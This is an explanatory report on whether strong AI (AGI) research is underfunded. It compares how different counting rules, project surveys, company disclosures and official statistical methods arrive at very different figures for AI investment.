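# Judging Whether Strong AI Research Is Underfunded

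## What does it mean to say that strong AI research is underfunded?

Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles one or a few tasks, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Companies, governments and universities pay for AI research, and some people have long complained that too little of the money goes towards strong AI. Some have also based forecasts on this complaint, claiming that strong AI is late because nobody funded it, or that it would arrive within years if somebody did.

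Budgets have no standard line for "strong AI", so anyone who says that strong AI research is underfunded has to decide which spending to count and what the total should have been.

### Two senses of "strong AI"

The term "strong AI" began in philosophy. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished two views of computers. On the weak view, a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses more exactly. On the strong view, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things.

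Searle argued against the strong view with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese symbols and English rules for matching one batch with another. In time the person follows the rules so well that the answers leaving the room are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but the person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

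The argument grants the machine its ability and denies it a mind. The later sense of the term keeps the ability and drops the question about minds. In 2005 *Forbes*, in an item that the Kurzweil Library carries as *Long Live AI* (2005), explained the "strong" AI forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". The clash with Searle's meaning was one reason why some researchers wanted another word. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, gives a second: the opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed a needless insult to the people who had built Deep Blue, the chess computer. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has himself claimed that AGI work is short of money, was editing a book on the subject around 2002 and asked friends for a title. Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". (Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase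 in 1997, as Goertzel later learned.)

From here on, this report uses "strong AI" in its later sense, defined by ability. The choice affects how we count funding. If Searle was right, no amount of spending on programs alone could produce strong AI in his sense. When the goal is ability, one can at least ask whether a given project brought it nearer, though people disagree a good deal about which projects do.

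### Four figures that all pass for "investment"

An invented company, Larkspur, raises $10 billion from investors in January. During the year it spends $1 billion on research, which covers its scientists' pay and the rented computers they use for experiments. It also spends $3 billion on a data centre, which counts as capital expenditure because the asset will last for years. The remaining $6 billion stays in the bank. In December Larkspur announces that it will buy $50 billion of computing over the next ten years.

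| Kind of figure | Larkspur's year |
|---|---|
| Research spending | $1 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $3 billion |
| Funds raised | $10 billion |
| Announced commitments | $50 billion |

A newspaper could defensibly say that Larkspur "invested" any one of these sums in AI. Adding them together would be worse, because it would count the same money twice. The $10 billion raised paid for both the research and the data centre. Not all of the data centre counts as research spending either, since Larkspur may use half of its chips to answer customers' questions.

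Real companies show the same spread. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $65 billion in a single round in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $17.5 billion in operating expenses that quarter and about $895.4 billion in spending commitments. The commitments were 51 times the quarter's expenses. In November, the company was also offering 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At those prices, it was seeking $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees.

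The largest figure, Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments, covers payments that run to 2045, and only about $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). About $213.8 billion depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, or is in contracts with a right to terminate. However, the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of payments under agreements with no fixed price. The expenses already booked also include some that bought no AI research. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching programme.

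Data on funds raised are comparatively easy to collect because commercial databases track investors' deals, but they can overstate or understate research spending. Larkspur's $10 billion overstates its research spending tenfold, while a rich company that pays for research out of its own profits may not appear in the data. Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2025) warns that its totals are probably too low because they cover only certain private equity deals and may miss companies' internal research, government money, data centres and chip-making.

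### What the claim asserts

A claim of underfunding has three parts: an amount spent, a rule for what to count, and a standard that the amount falls short of. Write R for the counting rule, S(R) for the spending that the rule picks out, and T for the standard of sufficiency. The claim is then

S(R) < T

Suppose a critic holds that Larkspur needs to spend $2 billion a year. If R includes only research, S is $1 billion and Larkspur spends half of what it needs. If R also includes the data centre, S is $4 billion and Larkspur spends twice what it needs. Both calculations are correct. If a critic leaves out R or T, their claim can't be checked against a budget.

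People who say "underfunded" can mean quite different things by T.

One meaning is that strong AI will come late because too little money is spent on it. Here T is the amount that would bring it by some earlier date. This is a claim about cause and effect, so testing it requires a theory of how money produces progress. The closest recent research deals with computing power (compute) more than dollars. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes with a given reliability. Both this horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper assumes that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that investment in compute produces better algorithms. It derives from this that growth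 in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, the model has agents reaching month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The seven-year estimate is large and depends heavily on the assumption that AI cannot quickly improve its own software without more hardware. The paper also describes the model's experimental support as limited. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, the organisation that devised the time-horizon measure, expected a milder effect, in which limits on compute would slow progress somewhat and extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. A low budget is also weak evidence of delay, because AI advanced quickly when it had little funding. Our World in Data puts corporate investment in 2021 at about 30 times its level eight years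 earlier, and stresses how rapidly the technology had developed on the small sums before that.

The claim can also mean that strong AI gets less funding than other fields. T is then another field's budget, and the claim is much easier to check, provided the same counting rule applies to both fields. This is also the easiest meaning to read too much into. Poetry gets less than oncology, but few people would call that a shortage without an argument that the two deserve equal treatment.

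The last meaning is that strong AI research gets less funding than would be best for society. Here, T is the funding level beyond which another dollar would do more good elsewhere. Finding it requires weighing benefits and harms across the whole economy. Models such as Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates the economic effects of automation, can help with this.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Someone who fears strong AI may agree that more money would bring it sooner, and conclude for that reason that society already spends too much on it. A field may also get far less money than its neighbours without progressing more slowly as a result, if progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

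### Why forecasters want the figure

In a 2014 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick discussed how to measure what goes into AI research. They thought that funding, computing power and "quality-adjusted researcher years" (working time weighted by how good the researchers are) were better measures than calendar years, because progress comes from research rather than the passage of time. Some people still forecast AI from how much the field has achieved per calendar year.

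Suppose a field spends $100 million a year for twenty years, $2 billion in all, to get from one milestone to the next, and its budget then jumps to $1 billion a year. If the next milestone is about as hard, a forecaster who counts years will expect it in twenty years, while one who counts dollars will expect it in two. The actual time may well fall between these estimates, since a field whose budget suddenly grows tenfold will probably waste some of the money.

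Leaving out secret spending skews the forecast when its share of total spending changes. Suppose that secret projects spent another $2 billion over those same twenty years and then shut down. The milestone then cost $4 billion, and the forecast based on spending moves from two years to four. If the secret projects kept running and grew in step with the open ones, total spending is now $2 billion a year and the forecast stays at two years.

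There were other reasons to estimate AI funding. Muehlhauser and Sinick pointed out that if a few funders pay for most AI research, persuading them could make the whole field more concerned with the long-term effects of AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, added in *Funding of AI Research* (2017) that investment shows how promising investors think AI is. One can learn this from the funds raised, even if the money never reaches a laboratory.

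### Two early attempts to add it up

Both groups tried to get the figures, but neither effort is current. Muehlhauser and Sinick offered theirs as a "quick and dirty" start. They gathered figures on funding and on the numbers of researchers, journals, publications, conferences, organisations and famous prizes, and compared AI with computer science as a whole. They preferred shares to totals because errors can cancel in a ratio. If a database misses 40% of the papers in both fields, both totals are wrong but the ratio is still correct.

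Sinick and Muehlhauser took most of their counts from Microsoft Academic Search, a database of research publications. It had a heading for artificial intelligence and separate headings for three related subjects: machine learning and pattern recognition, natural language and speech, and computer vision. The shares of computer science they reported depend heavily on whether those three subjects are counted as artificial intelligence.

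| Measure | AI heading alone | AI and its three neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 16% | 39% |
| Journals | 8% | 13% |
| Publications, 2005–2010 | about 10% | about 20% |
| Top conferences | about 10% | 16% |
| Organisations | 63% | 192% |

They settled on roughly 10%, partly because AI researchers had also won 6 of the 46 Turing Awards, the best-known prize in computer science. The count of organisations puzzled them, and they gave it little weight. A likely explanation is that a university with one AI paper counts as much as one with a thousand, and a university active in all four subjects counts four times. In hindsight, the narrow column is more troubling, because it leaves out the headings for machine learning and natural language research, the fields that today's language models grew out of.

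Muehlhauser and Sinick had much less data on funding. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had $636 million for computer science in 2011, of which $169 million went to its Information and Intelligent Systems division. Robust Intelligence was the closest to AI of the division's three programmes. Muehlhauser and Sinick did not have its budget, so they assumed that each programme got a third, which gave $56 million, or 9% of the computer science total. They did not look into funding from the military funders DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, from Microsoft, Google and IBM, or from outside the United States. The $56 million was a guess about one programme at one agency, and it covered AI of every kind. They said that their data could not support a firm conclusion.

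AI Impacts extended the NSF series in 2017 and added figures for private funding. The division's funding had grown by about 9% a year over two decades, but its share of NSF computer science spending fell from 26.3% in 2009 to an estimated 20.8% in 2016. The entire fall came in 2012, when the recorded total jumped by 47% while the division's own budget kept rising. This seems more likely to reflect a change in what the total covered than a decline in NSF's interest in AI.

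AI Impacts took its figure for private funding from CB Insights, a firm that tracks deals. CB Insights counted about $5 billion of equity investment in AI startups in 2016, eight times the 2012 level. A single Anthropic funding round in 2026 was thirteen times as large as that 2016 total, without adjusting for inflation. The count included companies that only applied existing AI to advertising or healthcare, and AI Impacts had not checked it. The page also collected government announcements, but not all of them were spending commitments. South Korea had promised about $840 million by 2020, the Pentagon intended to ask for $12 billion to $15 billion for AI weapons, and China's $15 billion was the size of a market it hoped to create. AI Impacts noted that the page was missing private funding other than equity deals, public research funding outside the United States, and international projects.

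A follow-up by AI Impacts (2023) was far larger but had the same gap. It found that about 9,000 AI companies had raised $267 billion between January 2018 and March 2023, equal to 19% of the funding for all software companies and 4.6% of the funding for all companies. The total excluded government contracts and Google's spending on its own AI research. Much of the funding it included had little to do with strong AI. The researchers looked at a small sample of the companies, and their impression was that many used fairly simple technology or did not depend on AI for their main business. The best-funded company on their list of notable AI labs was Cruise, a developer of self-driving cars, which had $15 billion to OpenAI's $11 billion.

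## What should count as investment in strong AI?

A counting rule is useful only if two accountants who apply it to the same books get the same total. People who discuss investment in AGI use at least four different rules, usually without saying which.

- Stated aim: a project counts if the people running it say that they are trying to build AGI.
- Method: a project counts if it follows an approach that the accountant thinks will lead to AGI, whatever its staff say about their goals.
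- Organisation: everything that an AGI lab spends counts, down to the rent.
- Contribution: any spending counts if it later turns out to have helped.

### Four rules, one set of books

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company from the previous section, announces that it is building AGI and spends $2 billion in its second year. It spends $1 billion on research into language models (the AI behind chatbots, which learns from large amounts of text), $100 million on making them safe, and $900 million on running its chatbot for customers. A startup spends $5 million on a system that reasons by formal logic, and its founders also say their system will become AGI. A university spends $50 million simulating a mouse brain to study disease. A chip company spends $1 billion designing graphics chips for video games.

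| Spending, in $ million | Stated aim | Method, if language models lead to AGI | Method, if logic leads to AGI | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur's language-model research | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Larkspur's safety research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Running Larkspur's chatbot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| The startup's logic system | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Brain simulation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graphics chips for games | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
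| Total | 1,005 | 1,000 | 5 | 2,005 |

The largest total is 401 times the smallest. The table has no column for contribution because that total can't be known yet. It could be anything up to $3,055 million, depending on what an eventual AGI needs.

Some of the zeros are debatable. Larkspur could argue that its safety budget should count because it set out to build an AGI that is safe to use, just as a car company counts brake design as part of the cost of developing a car. Someone who only wants to know when AGI will arrive would probably leave the safety budget out.

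Gamers in effect paid to develop the graphics chips that AI researchers badly needed. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a program that recognises images, on two graphics cards of a kind sold to gamers. Its success set off the boom in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), which led to today's language models. It is much less clear how much of the gamers' money to count. An accountant might count the whole cost of designing the chips, a share in proportion to the number that went to AI researchers, or whatever those researchers would have had to pay for chips of their own. Each is a fair reading of "contribution", and the resulting figures could differ enormously. The rule also can't be applied until AGI exists, and a forecaster wants the figure before then.

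Counting investment by organisation includes all of a chatbot's running costs, while counting it by stated aim includes none of them, even though customers' payments can fund research and their conversations can supply data for it. The line between research and running costs also depends on the technology. Ben Goertzel explained in Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, an interview recorded after GPT-5 came out, that nearly all commercial neural networks learn by an algorithm called backpropagation. At scale, this means training the whole network at once, so companies first train a model and then run it. Predictive coding, an alternative, would let each part of the network learn separately, and a model could keep learning while people used it. Nobody had made it work at a huge scale when Goertzel spoke. If somebody does, answering a customer and training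 the model will be the same activity, and accountants will have no obvious way to separate research spending from running costs.

### An attempt to list every AGI project

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to human civilisation, has twice tried to find every active AGI project in the world. Its executive director, Seth Baum, did the first survey in 2017. According to *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists, and searched Google and Google Scholar. He found 45 projects in 30 countries.

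Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the 2017 survey and found 72 projects in 37 countries. That was 60% more than three years earlier, but nearly all of the increase came from finding projects that already existed in 2017. The second survey added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it took suggestions from readers of the first. These sources supplied 26 of the 39 projects that were not on the 2017 list. Of the 39, 24 had already been running in 2017, and the researchers found one more that had been running then but had since stopped, which raised the 2017 total to 70. Over the next three years 13 projects became inactive and 15 started, so the field grew by two projects.

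Fitzgerald and colleagues mostly judged projects by their stated aims. They included a project if it identified itself as AGI or did research to build something that people consider to be AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). It also had to have shown some activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or an updated website. The activity did not have to show progress on AGI, and a project that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted. They excluded work that used only deep learning and related techniques unless its developers explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They did this because experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI, and because there was so much deep learning work that it would have far outnumbered everything else.

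They acknowledged that the boundary is a matter of judgement and that other researchers might draw it differently. Some of their decisions on hard cases are difficult to reconcile.

Two of the four largest projects in 2020, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic brain projects based in Lausanne. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI. Blue Brain said its goal was to build digital simulations of the mouse brain. The European Commission had committed $1 billion over ten years to the Human Brain Project, which covered neuroscience and medical data as well as simulation. Fitzgerald and colleagues included both because they treat a working computer copy of a brain as a kind of AGI. They left out the BRAIN Initiative in the United States and Brain/MINDS in Japan because they considered these basic neuroscience. Counting strictly by stated aim would probably exclude Blue Brain too,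 while counting by contribution might include all four brain projects.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also left out two groups that work on the safety of advanced AI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and MIRI, because neither was trying to build an AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI also had safety researchers, but their projects did count, so the same safety work could be included or excluded depending on who employed the researcher. IBM and Intel had both developed chips modelled on the brain, which Fitzgerald and colleagues classed as hardware that might help AGI research rather than as AGI research.

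For anyone interested in funding, the treatment of large companies matters most. The researchers searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found none. They included Microsoft Research AI, which had more than 100 researchers, though much of its work was not specifically on AGI. They left out Google Brain because it focused on narrow AI, even though it had done some AGI work with DeepMind. Goertzel pointed out to Digital Disruption that Google Brain produced the transformer, the neural network design on which today's language models are based. Google Brain may well have contributed more to AGI than most of the 72 listed projects put together.

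Counting projects by their stated aim can also include too many. Fitzgerald and colleagues found another 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI or something close to it but showed little or no sign of doing so. They left these out of their count of 72, and suspected that some were using the words to attract attention. Taking the descriptions at face value would have raised the count to 111.

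The researchers call their count of 72 projects a lower bound. They used only published information and searched mainly in English, so they expected to have missed some projects. Six projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, which suggested that about six others had no public presence in 2020. Deep learning projects might also need to be added if deep learning turned out to lead to AGI.

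These are all reasons the true number might be higher than 72. But the figure is a lower bound only for readers who accept GCRI's rule. A reader who thinks brain simulation has nothing to do with AGI should take projects off the list, and could end up with a lower number.

The number of projects is also a poor guide to spending. GCRI judged size mainly by staff and did not add up budgets. Thirty of the 72 projects had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and the smallest seemed to be one person's hobby. The largest were more than 100 times as big. None of the 39 newly listed projects had more than about 30 full-time staff, so missing them in 2017 probably left out little spending. Excluding most deep learning, however, could have left out a very large amount.

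### Does spending on language models count?

That decision would be much harder to defend today, because most of the money that anyone might call AGI investment now goes to language models. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Mocle (2025), who works at Open MIC, a nonprofit that presses companies to be more accountable, defined such investment about as broadly as possible. AI accounted for 46.4% of the value of venture capital deals in 2024, and Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle spent an estimated $197 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Mocle argued that this money rested partly on the assumption that more infrastructure would produce better AI products and eventually AGI. Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, treated $371 billion of expected spending on data centres and computing in 2025 in much the same way.

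Both were warning that investors might lose their money. A wide boundary suits that argument, while a narrow one suits the view that AGI research is underfunded. The two can treat the same company very differently. Mocle's figure for 2024 includes all of Amazon's AI infrastructure, but GCRI's researchers had examined the company closely four years earlier and found no AGI project. Amazon may have changed its plans in between, but a data centre that mostly serves paying customers is not obviously an AGI project in either year.

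People who believe that language models lead to AGI have a better case for counting much of this money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. If he was right, spending on the research behind OpenAI's models and on the computers it needs is investment in AGI.

Many AI researchers doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. A report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) drew on a survey of 475 people, and 76% of respondents called this outcome "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

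Journalists often misreported this result. The Decoder's headline was about language models, but the question covered all current approaches. According to Ticong's headline, 76% of researchers called AGI an "unrealistic goal", but someone can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect it by another route. It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents. AAAI let respondents choose their topics, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the AGI result probably also comes from fewer than the full 475 respondents. Two thirds of the sample worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, so the people working on scaling were at most a small minority.

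The survey also shows why counting academic research by its stated aim would work poorly. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Teun van der Weij noted that 77% of respondents prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and only 23% the direct pursuit of AGI. Counting by stated aim would exclude all the work of the 77%, though many of them may be doing research that an AGI will one day depend on.

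AI has progressed a great deal since the survey. By late 2026, systems built around language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, and finishing software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. Mocle's remark in March 2025 that scaling had plateaued now looks wrong. It is harder to say whether the respondents were wrong, because today's systems combine language models with other components. As Goertzel described to Digital Disruption, developers connect a language model to a program that checks its proofs, an interpreter that runs its code and reports errors, and a store of documents it can search. This could count as scaling up current approaches or as adding something new to them. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of respondents thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to come from symbolic AI, which works with explicit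 rules and facts. Joining a language model to a proof checker is at least a step in that direction.

The doubters hold two positions, which lead to different counts of investment in strong AI. Goertzel quotes Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for years, as saying that language models are an off-ramp on the highway to AGI. On that view, the money spent on them should not be counted, and it has done harm if it drew researchers away from better ideas. The other position is that language models are necessary but not enough. If an AGI needs both a language model and a kind of memory that nobody has invented, for example, scaling alone will fail, as the 76% expected, but the money spent on the language model will still have paid for part of the AGI.

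Goertzel is closer to the second position. He does not think language models are the "golden path" to AGI, but he thinks they can be components of an AGI system, and he sees the open question as whether they will make up 80% or 20% of it. These percentages describe shares of the system, so they should not determine how much of the spending on language models to count. All of the money spent designing a car's engine went into the car, even if the engine is a fifth of the car's parts.

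He also gives a reason for counting language models that would apply even if an AGI contained none. On the morning of the interview, he had used them to write about ten programs to test an algorithm, each of which would once have taken him half a day. He estimates that such tools make trying out research ideas 20 to 50 times faster. This is one researcher's impression of one part of the job, and the speedup for research as a whole is surely far lower. But if the tools speed up AGI research at all, language models have contributed to it in the same way as the gamers' graphics cards.

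Even so, Goertzel thinks that large companies neglect much of the research that AGI needs. His main example is predictive coding. He says that leading journals have published papers on it, but no big technology company has formed a group to scale it up because improving transformers is a safer way to make money. Goertzel runs several organisations that work on alternatives, including a team on predictive coding, so he stands to gain if funders agree with him. His complaint does make clear which investment to count, namely money for methods other than the one that already sells, so pointing to $371 billion of data centres does not answer it.

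Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who served on the AAAI panel, has made a related criticism. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* quotes him as saying that vast investments in scaling, without a comparable effort to understand what was going on, "always seemed to me to be misplaced". Goertzel and Russell could both be right even if AGI research as a whole has more money than it can use well.

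### Do definitions of AGI help?

One could try to settle what counts as investment in strong AI by defining AGI precisely. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade AI systems by how wide a range of tasks they can do and how well they do them. A general system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and "Competent" if it matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Higher grades run up to "Superhuman". They classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging" and AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow.

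These grades describe what a system can do, but an accountant needs to know what the work on it led to. Counting only the development of general systems would include ChatGPT and exclude AlphaFold, even though AlphaFold came from a lab whose stated aim is AGI and its developers may have learned things from it that they later used in general systems.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues offer a more exact measure in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they test for ten abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

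Gains in a score like this are a poor basis for deciding which spending counts as investment in strong AI. A single training run may improve several abilities and also produce something to sell, and the score can't be used to divide the cost among them. Counting only spending that raises the score would also miss research that has not paid off yet. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A team could work on that problem for five years without raising the score, then solve it in the sixth. None of the spending in the first five years would count as AGI investment, even though the solution depended on that work.

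Goertzel's informal definition comes closer to excluding some spending. He told Digital Disruption that an AGI should be able to generalise beyond what it has learned roughly as well as people can. He contrasted this with a suggestion he attributes to Altman, that a system able to do 95% of human jobs might count as AGI. Suppose a company pays to train an AI separately on each of several thousand jobs. All of that training is progress towards AGI under the jobs definition, but under Goertzel's it may be very profitable and still bring AGI no nearer, because the system has learned each job without becoming any better at handling a new one.

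All of these definitions describe the finished system. Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do rather than how it works, so that their grades will apply whichever method succeeds. An accountant therefore cannot use the grades to choose between the language-model column and the logic column in Larkspur's table.

They are more useful for setting T, the amount that spending should reach. A critic who says that strong AI needs another $20 billion has to say what the money should buy, because a "Competent" system could cost far less than a "Superhuman" one.

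## How do governments and statisticians count AI spending?

Official figures on AI spending cover all kinds of AI, and statisticians produce them in two main ways. In bottom-up counting, they identify the AI projects in records of individual projects and add up their budgets. In top-down counting, they multiply a broad total, such as a country's total software spending, by an estimate of AI's share. Muehlhauser and Sinick made a small-scale top-down estimate when they guessed that a third of one NSF division's budget went to AI.

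### Searching project records for AI

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles statistics on its members, has built a database called Fundstat from descriptions of government-funded research projects. *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (Yamashita et al., 2021) used it to estimate AI funding in 13 funding streams from eight countries and the European Commission. Statisticians would normally use a survey, but an OECD post, *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, explains that surveys need fixed definitions, which may be out of date by the time anyone responds.

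Yamashita and colleagues searched the project summaries for AI terms instead. They started with two existing lists of terms, one of them from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). To find more, they used a program that represents words as strings of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and looked in AI journals for terms close to those they already had. They removed the terms that were too ambiguous and repeated the search in the funding agencies' own databases. Finally, they divided the list in two. A project counts as AI-related if its summary contains one "core" term, such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", or at least two of the other terms, which have second meanings ("neural network" can refer to a brain).

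By this count, AI funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Part of the increase came from agencies whose data began after 2001. Among agencies with data for all of 2008 to 2018, funding rose from $525 million to $2.2 billion, or about 15% a year.

The count includes only two American agencies, the NIH and the NSF, which together accounted for $1.6 billion in 2019, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021). It excludes Pentagon money, classified research and anything from China. It also excludes research that companies pay for themselves, which the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics conservatively put at $9 billion for AI in the United States.

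The count also includes research that only uses AI. Suppose a hospital wins $5 million for a cancer trial and spends $200,000 of it on machine learning to read the scans. If the summary mentions machine learning, the trial is an AI project and all $5 million presumably counts. Yamashita and colleagues intended this, since their definition includes projects that use existing AI tools to make a new contribution to another field. About half of the 13 funding streams mostly supported applications of AI rather than AI techniques.

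Counts of US federal spending depend on poorer records. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a talk on the subject by Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Entries in USAspending.gov, the public database of federal grants and contracts, are often missing or mislabelled, and many barely describe what the money bought. A keyword search will miss AI spending in such entries. Agencies may also relabel old programmes. If an agency renames a $100 million data-analysis programme "AI-enabled analytics", the count rises by $100 million even though the agency spends nothing extra. Agencies are most tempted to relabel when AI is in fashion, so relabelling is likely to exaggerate growth in the years that interest forecasters.

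The published totals are hard to reconcile. *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence* (Lane, Owen-Smith and Weinberg) reports that the US government spent over $3 billion on AI in 2022, but warns that the figure did not come from a well-defined measurement process. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) cites a Brookings Institution count in which federal spending on AI R&D rose by $4.6 billion between August 2022 and August 2023. Spending is unlikely to have risen in one year by more than the previous year's total, so the two counts probably cover different things.

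Lane and colleagues propose identifying AI research by the people who do it instead of by labels. They found 3,143 NSF grant-holders who had presented work at major AI conferences. Payment records linked these researchers to more than 46,000 students, staff and collaborators. This approach can find AI research that keyword searches would miss, though some of the grants may have paid for work that had little to do with AI.

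### Multiplying totals by AI's share

The European Commission's research centre set out a top-down method for AI in 2020, in the Joint Research Centre's *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*. Fonteneau and colleagues, who worked at the OECD and the Commission, published a revised version in September 2025 and applied it to the 27 members of the European Union. They take each country's spending on ten items, mostly from its national accounts, and multiply each one by an AI intensity coefficient, the share of that item they attribute to AI. If E is a country's spending on an item and a is the coefficient, then

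AI investment = the sum of a × E over all items and countries

For 2023 the sum comes to €257 billion.

| Category | How they estimate AI's share | € billion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills: pay of computer specialists and university teachers, staff training | Mainly university places on courses with AI content | 105.3 |
| Data and equipment: software, databases, hardware, telecoms equipment | AI patents divided by patents in information and communication technology (ICT) | 95.4 |
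| R&D | Average of AI's shares of patents and of research publications | 33.4 |
| Other intellectual property: brands, design, organisational know-how | AI patents divided by all patents | 22.9 |

Few companies publish what they spend on AI, so the method needs two assumptions. The first is that customers buy AI in the same proportion as suppliers offer it, so if 20% of the software on the market includes AI, about 20% of software spending is for AI. The second is that patents reflect what suppliers offer, so if 15% of software patents concern AI, AI makes up 15% of the value of the software on sale.

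To estimate German spending on AI R&D, for example, Fonteneau and colleagues average AI's share of the country's patents (2.5% in 2021) and its share of research publications (15.1% in 2023), which gives a coefficient of 8.8%. Their tables imply that Germany invested about €123 billion in R&D of all kinds, so the estimate for AI is €10.8 billion.

The two proxies being averaged give very different estimates. Patents alone would put German AI R&D at about €3 billion, and publications alone at more than €18 billion. For all 27 countries, the totals are roughly €11 billion from patents and €56 billion from publications, and the published figure of €33.4 billion is the midpoint. Both estimates are doubtful because researchers can't patent many AI methods, and a 15% share for publications must include a great many papers that merely use AI.

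R&D is only 13% of the total, and some of the rest has little to do with AI research. When a German carmaker pays to build up its brand, 2.5% of the money counts as AI investment because 2.5% of German patents concern AI. The largest item is the pay of computer specialists, at €101 billion. To estimate what share of them work on AI, Fonteneau and colleagues divided the number of university places on courses with AI content by the number of computer specialists with degrees.

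### Where the proxies break

Lithuania's coefficient for data and equipment is 133%, which is impossible for a share. The country spent about €2.1 billion on software, databases, hardware and telecoms equipment of every kind in 2023, but the method attributes €2.8 billion to AI. This can happen because the searches for AI patents and ICT patents are separate. The AI search relies partly on keywords and the ICT search on technology classes, so a patent can be counted as AI without being counted as ICT.

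Several countries also seem to have very few patents. The ratio of AI patents to ICT patents is four to three in Lithuania, one to two in Croatia and Hungary, and one to three in Bulgaria and Malta. If Lithuania really had only four AI patents and three ICT patents, one AI patent more or less would change its estimated investment by €700 million.

Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia have no AI patents in the data, so their coefficients are zero and the method counts none of their software or computer spending as AI. Yet the university-places proxy puts the share of Romania's computer specialists who work on AI at 57%, the highest in the EU. Slovenia has a zero for specialists as well as patents, so its AI investment totals €69 million, while Malta, with about a quarter of Slovenia's population, has €512 million.

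Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and ran two checks. In the first, they averaged some of the patent-based coefficients with another proxy. For data and equipment, for example, they used the average of AI's share of ICT patents and its share of computer specialists. The EU total fell by only 6%, to €242 billion, because larger changes in national totals partly offset each other. Romania's total rose by 77%, while the Netherlands' fell by 20% and Greece's by 35%. The check did not change the coefficients for R&D and specialists' pay, two items that make up 52% of the total.

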